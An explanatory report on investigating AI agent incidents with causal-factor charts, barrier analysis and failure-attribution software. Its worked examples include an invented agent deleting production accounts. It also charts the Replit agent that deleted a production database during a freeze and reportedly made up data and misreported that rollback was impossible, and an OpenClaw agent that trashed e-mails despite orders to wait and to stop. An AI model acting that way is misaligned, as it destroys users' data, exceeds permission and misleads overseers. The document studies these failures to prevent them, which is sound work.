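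The team also has to account for sampling, because a model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how much its choices vary, and a *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include both. The reruns must use the original temperature, or the rates will be wrong. Using the original seed may reproduce the deletion, which is a good check that the team has rebuilt the input correctly. But the comparison needs a different seed for each run, because 20 runs with one seed may amount to a single observation repeated 20 times.

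A team can restore a copy of a database, but it can't unsend an e-mail or rerun a payment through a real bank. For tools that can't be reset, teams usually substitute a simulated tool that returns the replies in the original log. This works only while the agent sends the same requests as in the original run. Suppose a rerun of the deletion agent requests the server's host name before deleting anything. The log contains no such request at that stage, so the team has to write a reply, and the reply "accounts-prod" might well prevent the deletion. The team should report how many runs departed from the logged requests and what replies it supplied in those runs.

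Many incidents won't justify this much work. It makes most sense when the answer would change what the company does, such as whether it rewrites its harness or replaces its model. Software can also search a log for the decisive step, but its conclusions need checking too.

### What change analysis and barrier analysis add

A rerun tests a condition that somebody has already thought of, and change analysis is a good way to find such conditions. In DOE's version, investigators compare the incident with a problem-free occasion under five headings (what, when, where, who and how), judge the effect of each difference, and put the results on the ECF chart. DOE suggests asking why a system that worked 99 times failed on the hundredth.

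Suppose the same agent had carried out the same clean-up without trouble on 3 February:

| 3 March | 3 February | Effect of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test database was unreachable | Agent connected at first attempt | Agent looked for another address |
| Harness compacted the context | Run ended without a compaction | Restriction and address labels were missing from later input |
| Credentials permitted deletion on production | The same | None |

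The first row adds a condition to the chart that was only implicit in the timeouts. The second suggests the reruns described above. DOE advises investigators to identify the change as well as its results, because listing only the results may not lead them to all the causal factors. Here, the change is the compaction, which resulted in the entry "Restriction was missing."

The last row shows the method's main weakness. The credentials were just as dangerous in February, so comparing the two runs gives no reason to look at them.

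Barrier analysis does pick them up. It starts with a hazard and a target, lists everything that should have kept them apart, and asks how each barrier performed and why it failed. In DOE's worked example, the hazard is a 13.2 kV cable and the target is a pipefitter with a jackhammer. The drawings were preliminary and didn't show the cable, nobody had obtained an excavation permit, and the worker had no suitable protective equipment. For the deletion, the hazard is the delete command and the target is the production accounts:

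| Barrier | How it performed | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's instruction to use the test copy only | In the context until record 13, then missing | Harness's summary omitted it |
| Limits on the agent's credentials | Did not stop the command | Unknown until the access records arrive |
| Human approval of deletions | No approval in the log | Unknown; the harness may not have required any |
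| Backup | Apparently restored 3,950 of 4,180 accounts | Unknown |

The third row adds an oval to the chart, "Harness required no approval for deletions". Its outline stays dashed until somebody checks the harness's settings. NERC puts such findings directly on its power-line chart and labels each barrier as missing or broken. Here, the user's instruction was a broken barrier, and approval was probably a missing one.

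A missing barrier should not automatically count as a causal factor. The Glasgow chapter warns that counterfactual reasoning is hard to apply to failed barriers. For example, if the harness had asked a person to approve the deletion of 4,180 inactive accounts, that person might have recognised the address and refused, or might have approved it in two seconds because the request matched the task. At Savannah River, requiring a supervisor's approval stopped none of the attempts. The investigators would need to know what the approval screen would have displayed and how often people at the company refuse such requests.

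### From causal factors to root causes

A causal factor explains one incident, whereas a root cause should help prevent others. NERC defines a root cause as a fundamental cause whose correction would have prevented the event *by itself*. The credentials fit this definition better than the missing restriction does. If the agent's credentials had worked only on the test database, no wording of the summary could have led to this deletion. With the restriction restored, deletions still occurred in 2 of 20 invented reruns. NERC would probably class the missing restriction as a contributing cause, which is still worth fixing.

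DOE also looks for causes that underlie whole classes of deficiency. The credentials are then only part of the answer, and the root cause may be that nobody reviews what access agents receive. NERC adds that management must be able to correct the cause, and that the correction must not cost more than leaving the problem in place. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so it should look for an earlier cause that it does control, or take the evidence to the provider. NERC also expects few root causes, often three or fewer.

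DOE's 2024 standard has a *Causal Analysis Tree* for recording causes consistently. Its seven main branches cover design, equipment, human performance, management, communication, training and other problems. A code such as A3B1C08 gives the branch, a group within it and a specific cause. Analysts can count these codes across incidents to look for trends.

Several of the causal factors in the deletion have an obvious place:

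| Causal factor | Possible code | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary omitted the restriction | A5B2C08: written communication incomplete | Good |
| Harness's design did not provide for restrictions in summaries (presumptive) | A1B2C01: design did not consider all scenarios | Good, if the design documents confirm it |
| Nobody had tested the agent after a compaction (presumptive) | A1B4C02: testing of design less than adequate | Good, if the test records confirm it |
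| Management gave no direction on limiting agents' access (presumptive) | A4B1C03: management gave no direction on safeguards | Fair |
| Agent issued command to connect to production | Several in the A3 branch | Doubtful |

The tree's code for incomplete written documents fits a compaction better than its code for poor communication at a shift change. A compaction resembles a shift change, but the tree lists the shift-change code under verbal communication between people.

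### Whether a model's error counts as human performance

The human-performance branch (A3) seems to fit the agent's error well. In a "description error", someone performs the right action on the wrong object because the two objects are alike, as 10.0.4.12 and 10.0.4.20 are. In a "loss of cue", someone starts with a clear goal but loses sight of it because whatever prompted the action is no longer present, which resembles what happens when an agent's context is compacted. A third code covers a person who applies a familiar rule and misses signs of an exception. "If one server is down, try the next" could be such a rule.

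All three codes fit, and the log provides no basis for choosing between them. The tree separates skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors by how consciously or automatically a person controls an action. Description errors and lost cues are skill-based, and missing an exception is rule-based. This distinction has no established equivalent for a model, so an analyst would be choosing whichever description sounded best. DOE also notes that, strictly speaking, these codes apply to the actions of an individual "(human)".

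Some of DOE's advice for the A3 branch is still useful, such as establishing what each person was trying to do, paying attention to and aware of at critical points. For an agent, the closest substitute for this information is the text in its context. DOE also wants analysts to pair each A3 code with one from another branch, to explain what in the system allowed the error or failed to prevent its consequences. In the 2024 revision, DOE retired a code for inadequate checking of one's own work, partly because only hindsight makes it clear that a check would have helped. This is another reason to leave an agent's "failure to check" off the chart.

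The design branch (A1) has the opposite problem. It suits the harness, which somebody designed and could have specified differently. A model is also engineered, but its developers train it rather than write a rule for each output, so the proposal to try 10.0.4.20 may not have violated any specification. An investigator can code inadequate testing, or use of the model for an unapproved purpose, but those are failures by people around the model and don't describe the error itself.

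So the error fits neither branch well. It is probably best to keep A3 for people, code the harness and the testing under A1, and add a local category for model outputs, with the rerun rates listed beside it. Putting models in A3 would also distort the statistics, and a company that saw a rise in "human error" might retrain its staff when the errors came from its agents.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

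Ezell and colleagues designed their three classes of cause (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) for agents. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but they result from the other two. In the table below, "scaffolding" is their word for the harness.

| Item in the deletion log | Class | Entry in the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness produced a poor summary | System | Scaffolding functions ineffectively |
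| Test database was unreachable | Contextual | Tool is unavailable |
| Credentials permitted deletion on production | Contextual | Agent has excessive tool access |
| Agent proposed the second address | Cognitive | Agent draws a conclusion from insufficient information |

The last row improves on the Causal Analysis Tree. The investigator can support it from the log, where the input contains two unlabelled addresses, and doesn't have to decide whether the model acted automatically or by a rule.

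But the classes overlap, and the compaction could go in all three. The harness that produced the summary is a system factor, the vague summary is a contextual one, and the list of cognitive errors includes inadequate memory capacity. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors can blur, and advise choosing whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. That is sensible for one investigation, but a company looking for trends across many would need its own rule, such as always coding a compaction under the harness.

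Their framework is meant to generate hypotheses, so a factor's presence on the list is not evidence that it contributed to the incident. The investigator still needs the counterfactual test, and often reruns. According to the Glasgow chapter, checklists can also bias investigators towards particular categories, such as those at the top.

The larger gap is in management. The three lists include an agent with too much access, but not the manager who approved that access or the lack of any review. The Causal Analysis Tree has a branch for such failures. A company could reasonably use Ezell and colleagues' classes for the agent and its harness, and DOE's management, communication and training branches for the people around them. If it used only the agent classes, it would record that the credentials were too broad but not the management failures behind them, and the next agent might well receive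 the same credentials.

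## How well software can find the causal step

Reruns can test a suspected cause, but someone first has to identify one, possibly from thousands of records. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*, which means using the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible. Software can now do part of this work. It is better at identifying the agent than the step, and it usually returns one answer, whereas an ECF chart normally has several causal factors.

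### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. The agents were answering questions that required web searches, files and other tools. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for each question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a five-agent system that engineers designed by hand.

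Three experts divided the logs among themselves and recorded the agent at fault, the step and the reason. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, so they discussed those until all three agreed, and then checked each other's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, though most logs had ten steps or fewer.

The experts were looking for the *decisive error*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same run with the agent's action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The action is a decisive error if

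Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The labeling applies the counterfactual test to one agent action at a time, but the experts worked out τ′ by reading the log, without rerunning the agents. If several actions qualify, the earliest gets the label. This rule is only a convention for getting a single answer, so a log with three decisive errors gets the same kind of label as a log with one.

Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the labelled agent and step. In one method the model received the whole log at once. In another it received one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. These are the results when the model did not have the correct answer to the question:

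| What the method had to name | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Magentic-One logs (5–130 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, chosen at random | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Agent, from the whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Step, chosen at random | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step, from one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |

The benchmark's headline accuracy figures are 53.5 per cent for finding the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the step. Each figure averages results with and without the correct answer given to the model, and the two figures come from different methods. Choosing a step at random would score 11.6 per cent on the same basis, so the best method beat guessing by only 2.6 percentage points. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

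The methods scored higher when Zhang and colleagues counted near misses as correct. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the label 43 per cent of the time, which could be close enough for an investigator to know where to start reading. The methods also correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across all the Magentic-One logs. Software that is often wrong about individual runs may therefore still help a company find which of its agents causes the most trouble.

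### DCFA: a graph and simulated corrections

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and later methods do more than ask a model for its opinion of a log. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, try to stop the model from settling on conspicuous but harmless errors. Their method has four stages:

1. A model lists the steps that look wrong and gives a reason for each.
2. The model draws a graph of how the steps depend on one another. An arrow from step *p* to step *q* requires that *p* came first, that *q* would not have happened without *p*, and that *p* would plausibly be enough to bring about *q*.
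3. The model proposes a decisive error, using the graph, the log and the correct answer.
4. A second model tests corrections to the steps around the proposed error and chooses among those that help.

For the fourth stage, the software writes a corrected version of the log. It then joins the corrected steps up to step *i* to the original steps after it, and a model predicts the final answer. S(i) measures how close that prediction is in meaning to the correct answer. The contribution of step *i* is

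ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The search starts at the proposed error and follows the arrows in both directions for as long as the contributions are positive.

DCFA identified the right step in an average of 44.8 per cent of the short logs and 20.7 per cent of the Magentic-One logs across six models. The best rival method scored 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. DCFA took about five minutes per log.

A model judges the arrows and predicts what the corrections would do, without rerunning any agent, so the result is a reasoned opinion and not an experiment. Read strictly, the rule for arrows would leave all five timeouts in the deletion log unconnected, because none of them was necessary by itself. Using the correct answer is less of a problem than it may seem, since an investigator usually knows what the agent should have done. But the measure of similarity could easily fail, because "Deleted 4,180 accounts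 from the test copy" and "deleted 4,180 accounts from production" are nearly the same sentence.

### FAMAS: a comparison of many runs

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows a technique that programmers use to find bugs. In that technique, a line of code that runs in most of the failed tests and few of the successful ones is a good place to look for the bug. The paper's method, FAMAS, runs the failed task 20 more times. A model then converts every log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing.

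Each action gets a score based on how often it appears in failed and successful runs. Let *F* be the number of failed runs, *f* the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *s* the number of successful runs that contain it. The core of the score is

K = ½ × [f / F + f / (f + s)]

The first term is the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the second is the failure rate among runs that contain it. FAMAS discounts repetitions within a run when it counts *f* and *s*. It then multiplies K by three factors, which are larger if the action recurs in the original failed run, makes up much of what the agent that took it does, or appears in many of that agent's runs.

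Suppose somebody ran the whole deletion task 20 more times on copies of the databases, with the test database still unreachable, and nine of these runs deleted production accounts. With the original, that makes ten failures in 21 runs. The basic formula would give the following scores, using invented counts:

| Action | Failed runs (10) | Other runs (11) | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness writes summary | 10 | 11 | 0.74 |
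| Agent issues command to connect to 10.0.4.20 | 10 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Agent issues delete command on production | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The delete command ranks highest because it was part of every loss, which the investigator already knew. The summary ranks lowest because it appears in every run and so can't distinguish the failures from the rest. The credentials have no row because having a permission isn't an action. The statistics are more helpful when agents solve a task in several different ways and only one of those ways tends to go wrong.

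On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6 per cent of logs and the right action in 29.4 per cent. It identified the right action more often in the longer Magentic-One logs (41.4 per cent) than in the short logs (23.8 per cent), whereas DCFA did better on the short logs. The two methods' scores are not strictly comparable, because FAMAS identifies a kind of action, which may occur at several steps.

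One of the logs shows why comparing runs can help. A web search at step 3 used a poor description and returned the wrong results, and a search at step 21 repeated the mistake. A model given only this log picked a different action as the cause, apparently because that action's record contained the words "Error" and "file not found". The timeouts in the deletion log could draw a model's attention in the same way.

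Ge and colleagues report an average of 105 minutes per failure, nearly all of it spent on the reruns and on turning the logs into lists. Rare failures are a bigger obstacle than the time this takes. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in a thousand runs, 20 reruns will most likely contain no second failure, and every harmless detail unique to the original run will look suspicious.

### AgentDebug: a list of error types

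*AgentDebug* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by where they occur in the agent's work: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. An action error might be a wrong parameter, and a system error might be a failed tool. The software isolates the error that set off the others and gives the agent feedback for another attempt.

AgentDebug's developers labelled failed runs from ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and GAIA, one of the two question sets behind Who&When. AgentDebug was 17 per cent better than the strongest rival at finding the step, and its feedback raised the agents' success rate by a relative 26 per cent. These are improvements over other methods, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for DCFA and FAMAS.

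The better success rate is the more persuasive result, because it shows that the feedback often worked. Investigators should be more cautious about the error types. For example, the user's restriction was no longer in the context when the agent proposed trying the production address, so "constraint ignorance", one of the planning errors, may be the wrong label for that step even though it seems to fit. Before using such a label, an investigator should check that the constraint was in the context at that step.

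### How far the results carry over to real logs

The Who&When logs are much shorter than many real ones. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), they average 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* has 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, and people reviewed all of them. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has 50 failures with even longer records, with a median of 286,000 tokens.

On the second of these benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.471. F1 penalises both missed causes and false ones, and a perfect score is 1. The score rose to 0.608 when the software kept prompting the model to look for evidence it had not yet examined, but only to 0.479 when the software simply let it continue. Much of the difficulty with long logs therefore seems to come from finding the relevant passage, so an investigator should ask for several searches before accepting an answer.

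A more basic problem is that a label may be wrong or only one of several good answers. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test each diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. They use a simulated online retailer whose state they can restore exactly. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and supplies a replacement action. Five times, the software returns to that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. As a control, it replays the agent's own action from the same point five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

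The control matters because 28 per cent of the continuations succeeded without any correction when the software replayed the agent's own action at a random step.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 current models, raised the success rate by 51 points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43 points, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. These results are much better than those from 2025, but the conditions were favourable. The models were told that the run had failed, the agent made these failures repeatedly, and everything in the simulated shop could be undone.

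Diagnoses of single runs were less stable than the overall score. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them. Agreement between models is some evidence, but not proof, that the chosen step is the causal one. Replacements at the step that most other models chose gained 48 points on average, compared with 31 for replacements elsewhere.

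In one run, an agent handled a customer's late deliveries but did not send a correct e-mail about the compensation. Nine models replaced the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. Scoring against a single labeled step would have marked one of these two answers wrong. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which did worse than the agent's original action.

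Canale and Soulis also cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that on older test sets, always naming the last step as the cause is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Anyone choosing attribution software should ask the vendor whether the software beats that rule on the vendor's own test data.

### One step or several factors

For the deletion, a method that follows the Who&When definition would probably return records 16–17, the single model turn in which the agent proposed the second address and issued the command to connect. If the agent had asked the user what to do instead, the accounts would have been safe. The answer is defensible, but it covers only one row of what the chart contains:

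| Candidate causal factor | Main evidence | Could a method that names one agent step return it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent issued command to connect to production | Record 17 | Yes |
| Context contained no restriction to test copy | Records 1 and 15, and the exact input for record 16 | Only indirectly, by naming the summary, if it treats the harness as an agent |
| Test database was unreachable | The timeouts, and the database's own records | No |
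| Credentials permitted deletion on production | Company's access records | No |
| Harness required no approval for deletions (presumptive) | Harness's settings | No |

Somebody granted the credentials before the run began, so no step in the log can stand for them.

Wang, Li and colleagues call the single-step definition "quite limited", partly because an agent's work depends so much on the prompts it receives beforehand. Wang, Pei and colleagues add that coordination failures often can't be traced to one faulty agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the same symptom can come from the agent, an outside tool or the interaction between them. The deletion came from an interaction, since the test database failed and the agent responded by trying another address.

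A single step is still a reasonable target for a developer who wants to repair an agent quickly. *TRAIL* (2025) aims to identify all the errors in a log, though even a complete list would leave out conditions that nobody logged. DCFA also produces a graph, which can be more useful to an investigator than the step it selects. In one of its examples, agents had to find a missing character in a program. At step 8 one agent returned incomplete definitions from the web, at step 9 another passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 a third made up a solution. DCFA selected step 12 as decisive, but an ECF chart should show all three.

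### A division of work

In the arrangement proposed below, software fills in the parts of the chart that a person can check against a record, and people fill in the parts that need outside evidence or judgement.

| Task | Software | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Drafts each box, with its record number and the words that support it | Compare the box with the record |
| Repetition | Suggests folds and lists any differences between attempts | Check the outside system's records before accepting a fold |
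| Text in the context | Finds the first and last model input that contained a passage | Decide whether the passage belongs on the chart |
| Conditions outside the log | Lists records the team may need to request | Obtain the evidence and write the ovals |
| Arrows | Suggests links and the text or command behind each one | Accept or reject each link |
| Causal factors | Suggests several steps to test | Apply the test and place the marks |

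Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a framework with a similar emphasis on evidence. AgentRx draws up constraints that a run should satisfy, checks the trace against them, and records the evidence for each violation, rather than relying on one model's guess. According to *AgentRx*, the researchers labelled 115 failed runs, including some from incident management. The framework still aims to find one critical step, but its list of violations and evidence is close to what an investigator needs for an evidence matrix.

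An ordinary program can do the simplest checks on a draft, such as confirming that record 22 exists, that its time is 09:03:29 and that it contains "4,180". It can't tell whether the box interprets the record correctly. If the software drafted "Agent connected to spare test server" and cited record 18, the link would work and the record would show a connection, but nothing in it would support the words "spare test server". The reviewer has to read the record and check that it supports each word in the box.

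A person can check every link when there are only 26 records. With 10,000, the team could check every box on the primary line and every box next to a proposed causal factor, plus a random sample of the rest. If a random sample of 60 links contains no errors, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the links it was drawn from are wrong, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Checking links does not reveal missing events, so the team should also pick records at random and see whether the draft accounts for them.

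It seems wise for the team to write down its own candidate causal factors before seeing the software's, since an early diagnosis can narrow an inquiry. The team can then run the software more than once and test any step that appears on either list.

Published results support the part of this arrangement that keeps people in charge of the causal marks. They show that attribution software often identifies the wrong step, that its answer can change on a second try, and that long logs make the task harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues themselves advise using DCFA to "assist, not replace" human analysis.

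There is much less evidence on how well software drafts events. None of these benchmarks tested software on drafting an ECF chart, and none measured how many bad links a reviewer would catch or how much time a draft would save. A company could test this on a small scale by giving the same ten logs to two investigators. Each would chart five logs from scratch and five from a software draft, so that every log is charted once each way. A third person would count the errors and the hours.

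## Two accidental deletions charted from the public record

Outside investigators rarely get an agent's log. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's production database, and in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent removed e-mails from a Meta researcher's inbox. Both incidents became public when the people affected posted about them on X, and some details changed in journalists' retellings.

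Charts based on posts and press reports need a stated rule for which boxes are solid and which are dashed. Here, an event gets a solid box if someone who was there reported seeing it, if a screenshot or the company confirms it, or if another event in a solid box could not have happened without it. Explanations and second-hand reports get dashed boxes. When an agent wrote about its own behaviour, the solid box records only that it wrote the text.

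### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent, which wrote and ran the code. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

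The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates its entry 18 July, but the deletion may have happened earlier. Lemkin's post from that day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, describes "yesterday" and places the deletion after the day's work had ended, which suggests late on 17 July or early on 18 July. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

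| Key | Place | Time | Text in the box | Outline and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Primary | 17 July | Agent rewrote core pages with Lemkin | Solid: Lemkin's post |
| R2 | Primary | Unknown | Lemkin declared code and action freeze | Solid: Lemkin's posts, which leave its start time open |
| R3 | Primary | 17–18 July | Agent issued command that deleted data | Solid: R4 required it |
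| R4 | Primary, loss event | 17–18 July | Production database lost records on over 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies | Solid: Masad confirmed the deletion; the figures are unconfirmed |
| R5 | Primary | After R4 | Agent told Lemkin that it had panicked | Solid: screenshots |
| R6 | Primary | After R4 | Agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible | Solid: Lemkin's post |
| R7 | Primary | By 18 July | Rollback restored database | Solid: Lemkin's post |
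| R8 | Secondary | Before R1 | Agent changed code during earlier freezes | Solid: Lemkin's post |
| R9 | Secondary | Disputed | Agent generated false data | Solid: Lemkin's posts |
| R10 | Secondary | Unknown | Replit gave development agent access to production database | Dashed: needs Replit's change records |
| R11 | Condition | At R3 | Agent in development could delete production data | Solid: Masad's post |
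| R12 | Condition | At R3 | No software outside the model enforced the freeze | Dashed: needs the platform's code and settings |
| R13 | Condition | At R3 | Context contained the freeze instruction | Dashed: needs the exact model input for R3 |
| R14 | Condition | At R7 | A restorable copy of the database existed | Solid: R7 required it |

The chart has 14 boxes, 11 solid and three dashed. The primary line is entirely solid, which makes the incident look better understood than it is. No published record covers what the agent was doing just before R3, or what text in its context could have led to the command.

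Press accounts tend to fill that gap with the agent's own explanation. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote, after the deletion, that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes first. Tom's Hardware quotes one of Lemkin's questions to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" That question put the freeze and the accusation into the agent's context. A confession in reply is therefore weak evidence of what the context contained when the agent issued the command, so the chart has no separate box for the panic.

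Lemkin's account leaves unclear when the freeze began. He wrote that he and the agent had rewritten core pages by the end of the day, and that the deletion came next. He may have declared the freeze after the rewrite, or he may have made an exception for the rewrite during a longer freeze. In the second case, the context could have contained both an order to change nothing and more recent permission to rewrite core pages. A model that acts against one clear, current order probably needs a different remedy from one with conflicting instructions. R2's start time and the input for R3 would show which case this was.

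The false data raises a similar problem. SFist presents it as part of an attempt to cover up the deletion, but Tom's Hardware lists made-up data among Lemkin's complaints from before the day he discovered the loss. Data made up before the deletion can't have been an attempt to hide it. The agent may have made up data more than once, and the creation times of the false records would show whether any came after the deletion. Until those times are known, R9 stays on the secondary line with no arrow to the loss event.

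R6 shows why every box should name its subject. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit" had assured him its rollback did not support databases and that it had destroyed all the database versions. "Replit" could mean the agent or the company, and a wrong answer from the company's staff would be a different failure. SFist attributes the claim to the assistant, which fits the wording better, so the box names the agent.

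The rollback did work, although the summary of Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* repeats as fact that there was no rollback option. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation said the feature covered database changes, but the same passage refers to the "development environment", so a user might reasonably have doubted that it would help with production data. According to the documentation, a rollback also reverts the agent's conversation. Anyone investigating such a case should copy the conversation before rolling back, because it may contain the best record of the command.

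R11 is the clearest causal factor among the conditions, for the same reason as the credentials in the invented deletion log. R12 would probably pass the counterfactual test too, but someone has to confirm it first.

Masad's announcements match these factors fairly well. Over the weekend, Replit began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, which directly addresses R11. It was also developing a planning mode in which users could only chat with the agent. That would address R12 if the mode blocks the agent's tool calls rather than just asking the model not to make them. Masad added that users could restore a backup with one click, which limits a loss without preventing it. He also promised Lemkin a refund, which addresses no cause, and a post-mortem, which could settle all three dashed boxes if it is detailed enough.

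### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on the user's own computer and lets the user direct it by chat message. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. After using it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, she asked it to check her real one and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began removing mail anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

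The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Yue's posts and described her main screenshot, which gives times for her messages but no date. His entry appeared at 13:01 UTC on 23 February. If Yue was in the United States, it was not yet 6 pm there that day, so the incident took place on 22 February or earlier.

Reports differ widely on how much was lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted e-mails and Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reports the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "attempted to delete" e-mails. The agent itself wrote "hundreds". A command in the screenshot, also quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, targeted mail older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, so that command, at least, did not cover the whole inbox.

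| Key | Place | Time | Text in the box | Outline and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y1 | Primary | Before 6 pm | Yue asked agent to suggest deletions and wait for her order | Solid: Yue's post |
| Y2 | Primary | Before Y3 | Harness compacted context | Dashed: needs the session log |
| Y3 | Primary | About 6 pm | Agent issued command to trash mail older than 15 February | Solid: screenshot |
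| Y4 | Primary | 6:01–6:03 pm | Yue sent three stop orders | Solid: screenshot |
| Y5 | Primary | After 6:01 pm | Agent issued more commands to clear old mail | Solid: screenshot |
| Y6 | Primary, loss event | About 6 pm until Y7 | Mail service moved e-mails out of inbox | Solid: Yue's posts; the number is unconfirmed |
| Y7 | Primary | After 6:03 pm | Yue killed agent's processes | Solid: Yue's message to the agent |
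| Y8 | Primary | After Y7 | Agent told Yue that it remembered her rule and had violated it | Solid: screenshot |
| Y9 | Secondary | Preceding weeks | Yue used agent on toy inbox | Solid: Yue's posts |
| Y10 | Secondary | Before Y1 | Yue deleted "be proactive" instructions from agent's files | Solid: Yue's post |
| Y11 | Secondary | Before Y1 | Agent archived old mail in other accounts | Dashed: needs the session log |
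| Y12 | Condition | From Y1 | Real inbox was much larger than toy inbox | Solid: Yue's post |
| Y13 | Condition | At Y3 and Y5 | Agent could remove mail without approval | Solid: Y6 required it |
| Y14 | Condition | At Y3 | Context contained no instruction to wait | Dashed: needs the exact model input for Y3 |
| Y15 | Condition | At Y3 | Some "be proactive" instructions remained | Dashed: needs the agent's files as they were |
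| Y16 | Condition | At Y4 | Harness recognised none of the stop orders | Dashed: needs Yue's version of OpenClaw |
| Y17 | Condition | At Y5 | Context contained no stop orders | Dashed: needs the exact model input for Y5 |

This chart has 17 boxes, 11 solid and six dashed. The loss event overlaps in time with Y3 to Y5 because the agent removed mail in several rounds.

### Whether compaction explains the inbox deletion

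Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her explanation is plausible, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced much the same failure in their tests. But it covers two separate boxes, Y2 and Y14, and neither the summary nor the later model input is public. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there is also no public session log or full prompt.

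Yue wasn't certain that this was the full explanation. When another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding that she might have missed something, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

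Losing the clause "don't action until I tell you to" doesn't by itself explain why the agent removed anything, because the rest of Yue's request still only asked for suggestions. The press accounts mostly pass over this gap. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox "too", which may explain the deletion. A summary might have kept the larger task, added the new inbox to it and dropped the exception. The deletion would then have followed from the surviving archiving task as well as the lost exception. Y11 is second-hand and stays dashed, but it is the first thing to look for in the session log.

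The agent's later answer (Y8) appears to contradict the compaction theory (Y14), but it is no evidence either way. After killing the processes, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". Her question, like Lemkin's, had put the rule back into the context, so the agent could have answered this way whether or not compaction had removed the rule earlier.

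### Why the stop orders didn't work

Many reports have the agent ignoring Yue's orders to stop. OpenClaw's code suggests a different possibility. The harness has its own stop function, which ends a run without waiting for the model to respond. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that before this change, a message triggered the function only if it consisted entirely of "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A single "stop" would have worked. Yue's longer messages would not have:

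| Yue's message | Stops the run under the old code | Stops the run in version 2026.2.24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do not do that" (6:01 pm) | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" (6:02 pm) | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" (6:03 pm) | No | Yes |

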